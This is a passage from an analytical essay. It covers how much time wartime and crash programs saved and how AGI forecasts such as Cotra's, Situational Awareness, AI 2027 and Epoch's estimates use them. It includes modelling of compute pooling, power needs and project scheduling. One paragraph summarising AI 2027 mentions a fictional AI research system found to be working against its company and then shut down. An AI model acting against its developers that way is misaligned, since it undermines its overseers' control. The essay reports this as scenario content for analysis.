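# Wartime and Crash-Program Precedents for Accelerating AGI Development

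## The four programs and what it means to save time

A crash program is a development effort that gets exceptional money, priority and authority in order to finish sooner, despite higher cost and more waste. Four American crash programs recur in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence could advance: the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb; the wartime work on microwave radar; the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon; and Operation Warp Speed, the federal push for Covid-19 vaccines. People who forecast or advocate a government drive for artificial general intelligence cite these programs as proof that a state can greatly shorten the development of a technology.

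Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across the full range of cognitive work, though definitions differ in detail. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. A common measure of the effort behind a frontier model is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

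Appeals to wartime science predate the debate about AGI. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), the economists Gross and Sampat note that people often invoke the Manhattan Project as a model for directed research, including the search for a Covid-19 vaccine. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), they complain that it is often unclear which features of the wartime effort a writer has in mind, or how those features would carry over to another setting.

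### The programs

The Manhattan Project set out to build a fission bomb in time for use in the Second World War. The government had funded small uranium studies since early 1940, but the Army did not create the Manhattan Engineer District until August 1942, and President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, 1942 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). The project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August, and a civilian commission took over at the end of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

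Radar already existed when the war began. Britain's Chain Home radio stations gave short notice of incoming aircraft, though the Cambridge Historical Society notes that their range was very limited. The program that people cite is the American one on microwave radar. In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron, a device that generates radio waves about ten centimeters long, to Washington, and in October the organizers chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the site of a new laboratory, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE*. The National Defense Research Committee funded this Radiation Laboratory, as did the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which absorbed the committee in 1941. The laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak and closed on December 31, 1945. Its scientists invented almost half of the radar deployed in the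 war, according to Google Arts & Culture. The laboratory produced many devices over five years, so it has no single finish date to use in a comparison.

Apollo has the clearest goal of the four. On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. By then, American astronauts had spent 15 minutes and 22 seconds in space, according to *Project Apollo*. NASA ran the program, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon on July 20, 1969. The last of six landings followed in December 1972. The program's starting date is less clear. A NASA planning group had listed a lunar landing as its goal two years before Kennedy's speech, and the name Apollo was in use by January 1960, according to Air & Space Magazine. The Congressional Research Service counts from fiscal year 1960 and puts the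 cost at $19.4 billion, but notes that analysts disagree about when the program began and ended.

The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of safe and effective Covid-19 vaccines, the first of them by January 2021. Regulators authorized two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. In *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the Government Accountability Office called this considerably faster than any earlier vaccine in the United States. The audit also found that the companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, and that the program had not yet met its production goal.

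### Measuring the time saved

A record-breaking vaccine program that was behind on its own target shows why the word "saved" needs a definition. Schedule compression is the time by which a program finished earlier than it would have without the exceptional effort. Let *T* be the time the program took and *T*₀ the time it would have taken otherwise:

compression = *T*₀ − *T*

Nobody can observe *T*₀, so anyone who estimates the time saved has to substitute a baseline, *B*, and compute *B* − *T*. This estimate differs from the true compression by *B* − *T*₀. If the baseline is three years too long, the estimated saving is three years too large, no matter how carefully the actual dates have been established.

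Even *T* depends on when the clock starts. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb: about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. If the norm were, hypothetically, ten years, the saving would be three and a half years counting from the discovery of fission, or seven counting from the start of major commitment. The choice of starting point does not affect a comparison between the actual history and a true counterfactual, because both start at the same point and the saving is the difference between their finish dates, but it does affect any comparison with a duration taken from another project.

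Writers on crash programs use four baselines, often without saying which.

Comparing a crash program with a typical past project gives the largest estimates of time saved. A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO, so one that arrives within a year seems to have saved nine. But the usual pace is partly a choice. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they run the phases one after another in part to limit financial risk, since each phase is costly and they use its results to decide whether to pay for the next. A typical project may also have started with less knowledge or faced a harder problem.

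A rival's project is an imperfect measure of the time a crash program saved, because a rival faces the same physics but seldom has the same resources or makes the same decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Ord puts the Soviet program of 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and Soviet spies later supplied it with American results, so the four-year gap reflects both the program's disadvantages and the help it received. Germany is an even worse comparison. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, describes how German officials judged a bomb feasible in early 1942 but decided against a full weapons program because of the expense, the risk and the time it would take.

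Measuring time saved against the planners' own forecast is difficult because planners change their minds. Gosling records four forecasts for the atomic bomb. In May 1941 an American review committee thought a bomb could not come before 1945. Two months later a British report estimated about two years. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944, and by December he had revised this to the first half of 1945. The bomb came in July 1945, about two years late by the British forecast, a few weeks late by Bush's last one, and no later than the American committee had expected.

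**An estimate of what would otherwise have happened** is the only baseline that estimates *T*₀ itself. It is also the hardest to defend, since it requires an argument about who else would have done the work, with what money, and starting when. Wellerstein makes part of such an argument for the bomb. He thinks it is very easy to imagine a delay, or no program at all, if more officials had had a say in the American decision. This is a reasoned judgment about the direction of the effect, but not an estimate of its size in years.

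A hypothetical case shows how much the baselines can differ. Suppose a government orders a new kind of weather satellite and gives it crash priority, and the satellite reaches orbit after six years. Comparable satellites in the past took ten years, a neighboring country that began on the same day took seven, and the engineers had promised four. A private company was also planning a similar satellite, and the best later reconstruction suggests that it would have reached orbit six and a half years after the same start.

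| Baseline | Duration | Apparent result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical past project | 10 years | 4 years saved |
| Rival's project | 7 years | 1 year saved |
| Planners' own forecast | 4 years | 2 years late |
| Estimate of what would otherwise have happened | 6.5 years | 6 months saved |

A minister could say the program saved four years and an auditor could say it finished two years late, and both would have their dates right because they would be using different baselines. If the reconstruction is sound, the crash effort saved six months. The engineers' four-year estimate already assumed crash priority, so the overrun shows only that they were too optimistic about what that priority could do, not that the effort saved no time.

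### Fast, faster, and faster because of the state

People who cite the precedents often mix different claims. The weakest is that a program was fast, which describes how long it took but not why. A program can be fast because the problem was ready to be solved. In slides for the Graduate Institute in Geneva (2021), Gross points out that the wartime and Covid-19 efforts both drew on knowledge of radar, penicillin and mRNA that predated the crisis. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), Gross and Sampat observe that wartime urgency mostly forced the research agency to take basic science as given. GAO reports that none of the main vaccine technologies in Warp Speed required researchers to grow the virus, and that this sped up development. Any well-run vaccine effort in 2020 would have had that advantage.

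The claim that a program was faster than it would have been depends on *T*₀, so a short duration alone cannot establish it. Attributing the speedup to the state requires a further step, since a war or a pandemic also makes companies, universities and foundations hurry. The first clinical trials of Covid-19 vaccines had begun by the end of March 2020, at least six weeks before the government announced Warp Speed. Private foundations paid for most of the American work on fission in 1939 and 1940. Part of any acceleration may come from the emergency itself, or from people who would have acted without a federal program.

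The government's share of the credit for any time saved will differ by program. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing. Probably no one else would have paid for either on a similar schedule, so if those programs saved time, the government has a strong claim to the credit. Vaccine companies had other possible buyers and their own reasons to move quickly, so separating the federal contribution from theirs takes much more evidence.

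### The argument from precedent

With these distinctions in place, the case for a government AGI program can take the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Manhattan Project, wartime radar, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed each saved much time.
2. State mobilization was the cause of the saving.
3. The conditions that let mobilization work in those cases also hold for frontier AI.
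4. Therefore, state mobilization would bring AGI much sooner.

The following sections test the first three statements. Premise 1 requires a large *T*₀ − *T*, and a large *B* − *T* cannot substitute for it. Premise 2 depends on the federal contribution in particular. Premise 3 is about the present, and the conditions most in question are a known target, a shortage of private funding, and mostly physical engineering work. Someone could accept everything admirers of the Manhattan Project believe about it and still reject the conclusion if frontier AI lacks those conditions. Ord thinks the bomb holds useful lessons for AI but warns against reading it as a map. He expects companies to take the place of competing national programs, and he sees no guarantee that even the same process would turn out the same way twice.

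People have already made this kind of argument about energy policy. In 2009 a member of Congress introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, with seven technical goals ranging from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion. The House rejected it as an amendment by 256 votes to 172. That year the Congressional Research Service compared energy research with the two older programs and found that the analogy failed at premise 3. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one specific goal and a government customer, whereas energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, and its products had to sell on the open market.

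Federal energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, which is more than Apollo at $98 billion or the Manhattan Project at $22 billion. Most observers consider it less successful than either, and people rarely cite it as an example of what a determined state can do. An advocate of mobilization could fairly answer that it was never a crash program on the same scale, since its spending peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP and each of the other two reached 0.4 percent. Still, people who look only at celebrated successes will overestimate how much time the next program is likely to save.

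## How AGI forecasts and scenarios use these precedents

Writers on AGI cite the crash programs for their budgets, their organization, how governments came to support them and, least often, their speed. Yet the argument from precedent depends on speed. An author who mentions the Manhattan Project and gives a date for AGI may have based the date on something else, such as the growth of training compute. One test is whether removing the precedent would change the author's timeline.

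### A ceiling on spending

The earliest of these forecasts uses the precedents to estimate how much anyone would spend. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation required from analogies with the brain and evolution, then compared it with how much computation somebody might pay for. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, capped at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She based the cap on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopts the same threshold and puts it at $233 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP in 2021.

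Cotra's cap allows more spending than the precedents behind it. She caps the cost of a single training run at 1 percent of GDP, while the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked at 0.4 percent for a year's spending on a whole program. At her doubling time, spending takes 2.6 years longer to reach 1 percent than to reach 0.4 percent.

The ceiling also had little effect on her dates. Going from $1 billion to $233 billion takes just under eight doublings, so her projected spending does not reach the ceiling until about 2041. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040. The precedent could therefore affect only the later part of the forecast, and the assumed growth rate mattered far more. Epoch AI estimated that the dollar cost of training compute grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, or doubled about every seven months. At that rate, spending would reach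 the ceiling in less than five years instead of nearly sixteen.

Private spending has since exceeded what Cotra projected, so her forecast is now mostly of historical interest. She used the Manhattan Project only as evidence that a rich country will pay such a sum for something it badly wants, and her argument doesn't depend on how long the bomb took to build.

### Governments that wake up late

In "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He calls the claim descriptive, though he plainly thinks such a project is necessary. His model is a government that ignores a danger for a long time and then reacts all at once. One of his examples is the United States in early 2020, when the country went from dismissing Covid-19 to shutting down within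 weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP in emergency spending. The example does not include Operation Warp Speed.

His other example is the Manhattan Project, which he presents as a case of delay. After Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee that did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was coming, but the American committee ignored its report for months. Aschenbrenner dates the start of the full-scale effort to December 1941. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants a year later, so the delay was even longer by that measure.

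The only length of time that Aschenbrenner takes from the history of the bomb is the year that Szilard estimated was lost. Szilard had himself been asking those officials for money. If he was right, an earlier start would have produced the bomb sooner, but his estimate doesn't show how much time the crash effort saved once it was running.

Aschenbrenner gets his dates by extrapolating AI progress. He expects AI to be rapidly automating its own research by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest humans) by 2030. He gives no dates for a world without the project. He comes closest to claiming acceleration when he predicts that a trillion-dollar computing cluster will be built in record time, but he gives no baseline for comparison.

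He argues for state control for other reasons. He thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese espionage, and that this alone is nearly enough to require a government project. He does not want chief executives or nonprofit boards to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it can slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. None of these reasons requires the government to be fast, and he expects it to be late and clumsy. A project that began in 2027 or 2028 would start only two or three years before he expects superintelligence, so it could not save much development time.

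Events in 2026 allow a partial check of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House, which had come to office promising to free AI from government constraints, was preparing 15 months later to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The trigger was a new class of models that could find security flaws quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public. Aschenbrenner was arguably right both in listing autonomous hacking among the demonstrations that might frighten Washington and in predicting that its mood would change around 2026 or 2027.

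The response took a different form. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, and senior officials reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the companies. Deciding which models may be released and seeing them early do not speed up development of the next one. The government began to take AI seriously roughly when forecast but did not start a crash program, which suggests that a forecast of government attention should not count as a forecast of a crash program.

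### Slogans and templates

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a program modeled on the Manhattan Project its leading recommendation. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the commission's call for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. It also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Both phrases convey urgency, but only the commission's states a goal. Neither includes a date, baseline or mechanism, so nobody could turn them into an estimate in months. They may still have mattered politically because they present AI as a particular kind of problem.

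*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) answered the commission by proposing Apollo as the better template. Chessen is a former diplomat working at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They dislike that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use. They fear that a secret AGI program would make the public distrust AI, just as the association with nuclear weapons damaged nuclear power. They also fear it would provoke a race to build infrastructure, which China excels at.

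Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style program would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt AI, fund research into alternatives to today's models, and invest in safety, shared data and energy. Some of this, especially the energy and research spending, could bring AGI sooner, but they don't estimate the effect. Most of the program concerns how widely Americans use AI once it exists. Apollo is an odd model for this, because it had a single goal and a deadline, while Chessen and Martell want progress on many uses at once. They borrow its openness and civilian leadership but not the single goal and deadline, which are the features most likely to explain its pace.

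Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison more generally. She thinks it has prevailed over dozens of rival analogies and is misdirecting policy, and she names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three parts of it that writers have not examined enough. Another is command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the comparison useful to the extent that it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person, as the heads of AI companies now decide alone whether to release a model. But she also notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and members of Congress have tried to limit it.

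This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that the government should be in charge because its chain of command has proved itself with nuclear weapons. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would subject it to elections and courts. He is right that this matters a lot, but it could still leave one person deciding. Gibbons also wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a crash program is badly suited to provide.

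### Pooled compute in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, includes a detailed plan for state mobilization. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, although their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

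In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts giving OpenBrain larger contracts in late 2026. A footnote describes the contracts as carrying a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. The authors are not at all confident about this arrangement and picked it for concreteness. In August 2027, the White House draws up a contingency plan under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders first and direct industrial resources for national defense. If China threatened the American lead, officials would take the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

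The footnotes show more clearly than the story how hard this would be. According to them, the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the other chief executives resisted, and the government might have to buy them off. The footnotes also explain that American companies hold about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, but the figure is only 50 percent because the rest of their compute is in small clusters, runs critical services, or would take too much work to secure.

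The story has two endings, and the government carries out the plan only in the "slowdown" ending. In November 2027 the President uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The plan works because the competitors' leaders cooperate. They file no lawsuits, accept token payments and get seats in the new organization.

The merger is meant to stop China from overtaking OpenBrain, which has deliberately slowed down, rather than to speed up AGI. By then OpenBrain has already built a system that is better at AI research than any human, found that it was working against the company, and shut it down. Its safer replacement speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for the abandoned system. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in this ending, and in December 2027 in the other, where the trailing companies keep their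 data centers. The ending with the mobilized state is four months slower because of the decision to retrain, not because of the merger.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, even an extreme consolidation brings gradual gains that are surprisingly small at first. After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as its Chinese rival, but three months later its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for the rival's AI.

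Later in the scenario, *AI 2027* uses a second wartime precedent, this time one with a rate. It models a robot economy on the conversion of car factories to plane and tank production in the Second World War. In the slowdown ending, it calculates that converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, since the country builds about a million cars a month. It assumes that conversion goes about five times faster than the historical rate because superintelligent AIs direct every step. The factor of five is a judgment, which *AI 2027* describes as reasonable but very uncertain. Because the conversion happens after superintelligence exists, it cannot be evidence that a state could bring AGI forward.

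### What a multiple of compute is worth in time

Since the DPA plan raises OpenBrain's compute by a factor of 2.5, one can work out how much time that would be worth even though the authors do not. Let *m* be the multiple by which pooling raises a project's compute, and *g* the factor by which its compute would have grown each year anyway. The project reaches at once a level that it would otherwise have reached after *t* years, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *m*. Therefore

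*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI uses a trend of fourfold annual growth for the compute used in the largest training runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that the leading company's total compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that putting American compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have.

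| Multiple of compute | Time gained if compute grows 3.4 times a year | Time gained if compute grows 4 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 14 months |

The faster compute is already growing, the less time a given increase saves. If compute grew by half each year, a fourfold increase would save almost three and a half years. Frontier AI compute grows so quickly that even a drastic consolidation saves about a year.

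The gain from pooling also comes only once. Dean splits the factor of 3.4 into 2.25 from growth in the world's stock of AI chips and 1.5 from the leading company's rising share of that stock. If a company could keep gaining share at that rate, it would go from 20 to 50 percent in a little over two years without government help. A merged project would use up this source of growth on its first day and could then grow only as fast as the stock.

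### Epoch's two years

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, go further than anyone else discussed so far by using the budgets of the old programs to estimate a lead in years. They imagine a project, started by the US government, that takes over private compute and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They stress that they are neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

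The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending peaked at 0.8 percent of GDP during Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assume the larger amount is spent each year for three years, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware. They also assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. If all the chips train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical peak, the run would use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

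They then reach a similar figure by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. They project that the United States will have AI chips equal to 27 million Nvidia H100s, which they say would deliver about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the assumptions of their first calculation, the same chips would deliver about 1.9 × 10²⁹. The lower figure fits their headline claim of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by the end of 2027.

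That would be about 500 times the largest known training run as of July 2025, xAI's Grok 3, which used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years. Counting from publication in July 2025, the trend would reach that size at the end of 2029, which would put the project two years ahead. Counting from Grok 3's release in February 2025 shortens the lead by about five months.

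Their baseline is an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, but they take only the size of the budget from history. The two-year figure comes from the trend in training compute, so it doesn't depend on how long the atomic bomb took to build.

The budget is also open to question, because the 0.8 percent figure covers all of NASA, while the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo itself at 0.4 percent. Using the smaller share halves the money and the compute, a delay of six months if compute grows fourfold each year.

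It is also doubtful that the project would add much to total spending on AI hardware. Berg and Ho point out that its $244 billion a year is close to the roughly $230 billion that Americans would spend anyway, according to their extrapolation of Nvidia's sales. (Private spending in 2026 has gone well beyond that.) The project would buy roughly the chips that companies were already going to buy, so the two-year lead has to come almost entirely from using them differently.

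At fourfold growth per year, two years of growth is a factor of 16. Pooling accounts for a factor of four or five, equivalent to 12 to 14 months of growth. The remaining factor of three or four must come from using the whole pool for a single training run, which companies do not normally do with their own chips. Dean projects that the leading company of 2027 will spend only about a fifth of its compute on training runs and more than that on research experiments. The rest will go to generating data, running AI research assistants and serving customers.

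A company that wanted a bigger run could stop its experiments and turn away its customers for 100 days without a government's help. Companies don't do this, which suggests they think they would lose too much, though a state that cared less about revenue might judge differently. Only the pooling requires state power, and it accounts for about one of the two years. Berg and Ho give the same figure for consolidation alone.

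### The power estimate

Berg and Ho appear to have made a mistake about the electricity supply for a single training run of this size. They calculate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average consumption, and conclude that power would not hold the project back for a while.

Their inputs are an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10,200 watts, an overhead of 10 percent for cooling and other equipment, hardware that becomes 40 percent more efficient each year, and a utilization of 0.4. Without the last two,

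27 million × (10,200 W ÷ 8) × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW

Efficiency gains lower this total, but not to 7.4 GW. Hardware that improves by 40 percent a year is about 2.3 times as efficient after two and a half years, so even if every chip arrived at the end of 2027, the total would still be about 16 GW. The published figure makes sense only if Berg and Ho also multiplied by the utilization rate.

The 7.4 GW estimate should not include the 40 percent utilization factor. Utilization measures how much of a chip's peak arithmetic goes into training the model. A chip at 40 percent spends much of its time moving data or waiting for it, and it keeps drawing power while it does. The operator also has to build a power supply for the full load. Removing the factor gives 7.4 ÷ 0.4, or 18.5 GW. As a separate check, Dean estimates that data centers need 550 to 750 watts per H100 equivalent over 2025 to 2027, which comes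 to between 15 and 20 GW for 27 million of them.

The correction matters to their argument about a single site. They note that gas plants already planned for 2027 would add 8.8 GW, which is enough for a 7.4 GW cluster but less than half the corrected load of 18.5 GW. They also suggest expanding a data center project at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, by diverting power from other plants in the state. By their figures, this would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. With the corrected load, it would take about 10 or 29 percent, which residents would surely notice. If the site got only 7.4 GW, it could run about 40 percent of the chips, and the project would lose eight months of its two-year lead.

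The mistaken figure does not affect the estimate of the chips, but Berg and Ho's confidence that one site could get enough electricity depends on it. They chose a single site because it is the hardest case, and a project that spread the run across several sites would find power more easily. Dean expects American AI data centers as a whole to use about 50 GW by the end of 2027.

### Compute brought forward

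These estimates are all in months of compute, and gaining a year in compute does not bring AGI a year closer. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. If pooling moves compute ahead by 12 months while algorithms stay on schedule, overall progress moves ahead by about six months. This rough estimate could be too low, because a project with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. It could be too high if the project uses every chip for one giant training run, as in Berg and Ho's calculation, because it would then run fewer experiments.

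A merger would also cause delays. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to move to a secure site and submit to extreme vetting and constant monitoring, but he makes no allowance for the disruption. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25 percent, and the American project has a smaller slowdown of the same kind.

No one knows whether AGI requires 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If much less is enough, companies may build it before a national project is under way. If something other than compute is missing, a larger training run will not supply it. Berg and Ho warn that so large a jump in compute needs smaller trial runs first, which take time. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train, and required far more human effort, than expected.

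## How money and priority shorten a development project

A government that wants a technology sooner can fund several rival attempts at once, start building before the tests are over, or order production of something that may not work. It can also take labor and materials from other users and put one person in charge. These methods have different drawbacks and fail in different ways, and none saves time unless it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

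### The critical path

In *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) drew an engineering project as a diagram of activities, with arrows showing which activities had to wait for others, and gave each activity a time and a cost. From these they could calculate a range of schedules, each with a known length and cost.

Suppose engineers need 12 months to build a rocket engine and eight to build a stand for testing it. Both jobs can start at once, and the tests take six months after both are ready, so the project takes 18 months. The stand will be ready four months before the engine, so paying to finish it sooner won't shorten the project. Each month cut from the engine work shortens the project by a month, up to four months. At that point both jobs take eight months, and the manager has to pay to speed up both to shorten the construction phase further.

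Suppose it costs $10 million to cut a month from the engine, $3 million from the stand and $25 million from the tests. The first four months saved cost $10 million each. The next ones cost $13 million each, because the engine and the stand must both be shortened. Once neither can go any faster, further savings must come from the tests, at $25 million a month. The price rises because a sensible manager buys the cheapest months first, and because more steps become critical as the schedule shrinks.

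Some steps do not respond to money at all, and these set a floor. Let *f* be the fraction of the project's duration that extra resources can speed up, and *s* the factor by which they do so. If the steps follow one another, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The parts of a project that can't be accelerated limit how much faster the whole can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose eight years of a 12-year project can go four times faster. Those eight years become two and the other four don't change, so the project takes six years, a speedup of 2.

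| Factor *s* on two-thirds of the project | Duration | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no crash effort) | 12 years | 1 |
| 2 | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 years | 2 |
| 8 | 5 years | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 3 |

This project's speedup cannot exceed 3, whatever its budget. The fraction *f* is a share of time along the critical path, which can be very different from a share of spending. If a factory takes nine-tenths of a project's money but only a tenth of its schedule, building it instantly would make the project only 11 percent faster.

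### Parallel approaches

When nobody knows which solution will work, a crash program can try several at once. If *n* approaches each have a probability *p* of success and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each approach has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30 percent with one approach, 51 percent with two and 83 percent with five. The second approach adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds seven, though both cost the same.

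Independence is a strong assumption. Five teams may all need an alloy that nobody can make, or may rely on the same mistaken theory. Let *c* be the chance of a problem that defeats every approach. For each approach to have a 30 percent chance of success overall, its chance when no such problem arises must be 0.3 / (1 − *c*). If *c* is 40 percent, that chance is 50 percent, and the probability that at least one of five otherwise independent approaches succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58 percent.

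| Chance of a shared failure | One approach | Five approaches | Ten approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 20% | 30% | 72% | 79% |
| 40% | 30% | 58% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With a 40 percent chance of shared failure, doubling the effort from five approaches to ten adds about two percentage points to the chance of success. Shared failures are also more likely when one organization runs everything. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, warned that parallel teams inside a single organization tend to stick to the narrow range of approaches its professional leaders favor. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missile warheads as they reentered the atmosphere.

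In 1961, the RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson used an invented fighter aircraft to show how a higher chance of success can save time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) starts from his example. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then reveal either a good design (40 percent likely), which needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once and develop a good one if any of them is good.

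| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Extra cost per month saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | None (cost falls) |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

The second prototype pays for itself because it often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design, which would be expensive. After that, each month saved costs more than the last. Nelson assumed that saving a month was worth $1 million to the Air Force, which makes three prototypes the best choice. The aircraft takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development.

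Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper strategy: building one prototype and starting another only if the first turns out badly. Trying up to three in turn costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. Building all three at once saves about 19 months but costs $10.4 million more. Building them in turn also lets engineers learn from one failure before they start the next attempt, a benefit not counted in these figures. Teams that start together lose that benefit, though they can trade ideas along the way.

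### Building before the tests are over

Concurrency means starting a later stage before an earlier one is complete. It can shorten a project below the floor in the speedup formula because it removes some of the waiting between steps instead of making each step faster. However, people begin the later stage before they have learned everything they would have learned from the earlier one.

A hypothetical weapon needs 12 months of tests and a factory that takes 18 months to build, or 30 months if the tests come first. If construction starts halfway through the tests, the factory is ready after 24 months. If the last test then exposes a fault that makes the half-built factory useless, clearing the site takes four months and rebuilding takes another 18, so the factory opens after 34 months. If the chance of such a fault is *r*, the expected duration is 24 + 10*r* months. Overlap therefore saves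 time on average as long as *r* is below 60 percent, but the builders lose six months' work whenever the fault appears. Concurrency suits a design that is nearly settled, but not one that engineers are still changing.

At-risk investment is spending on production before knowing whether the product works. Suppose a drug company can deliver six months earlier by building a $200 million factory during the clinical trials. If the drug works, the company loses only some interest, because it would have needed the factory anyway. If the drug fails and the factory has no other use, the company loses the $200 million. With an 80 percent chance of success, the expected loss is $40 million and the expected gain is 4.8 months, so each month gained costs about $8 million. With a 30 percent chance, each month costs about $78 million.

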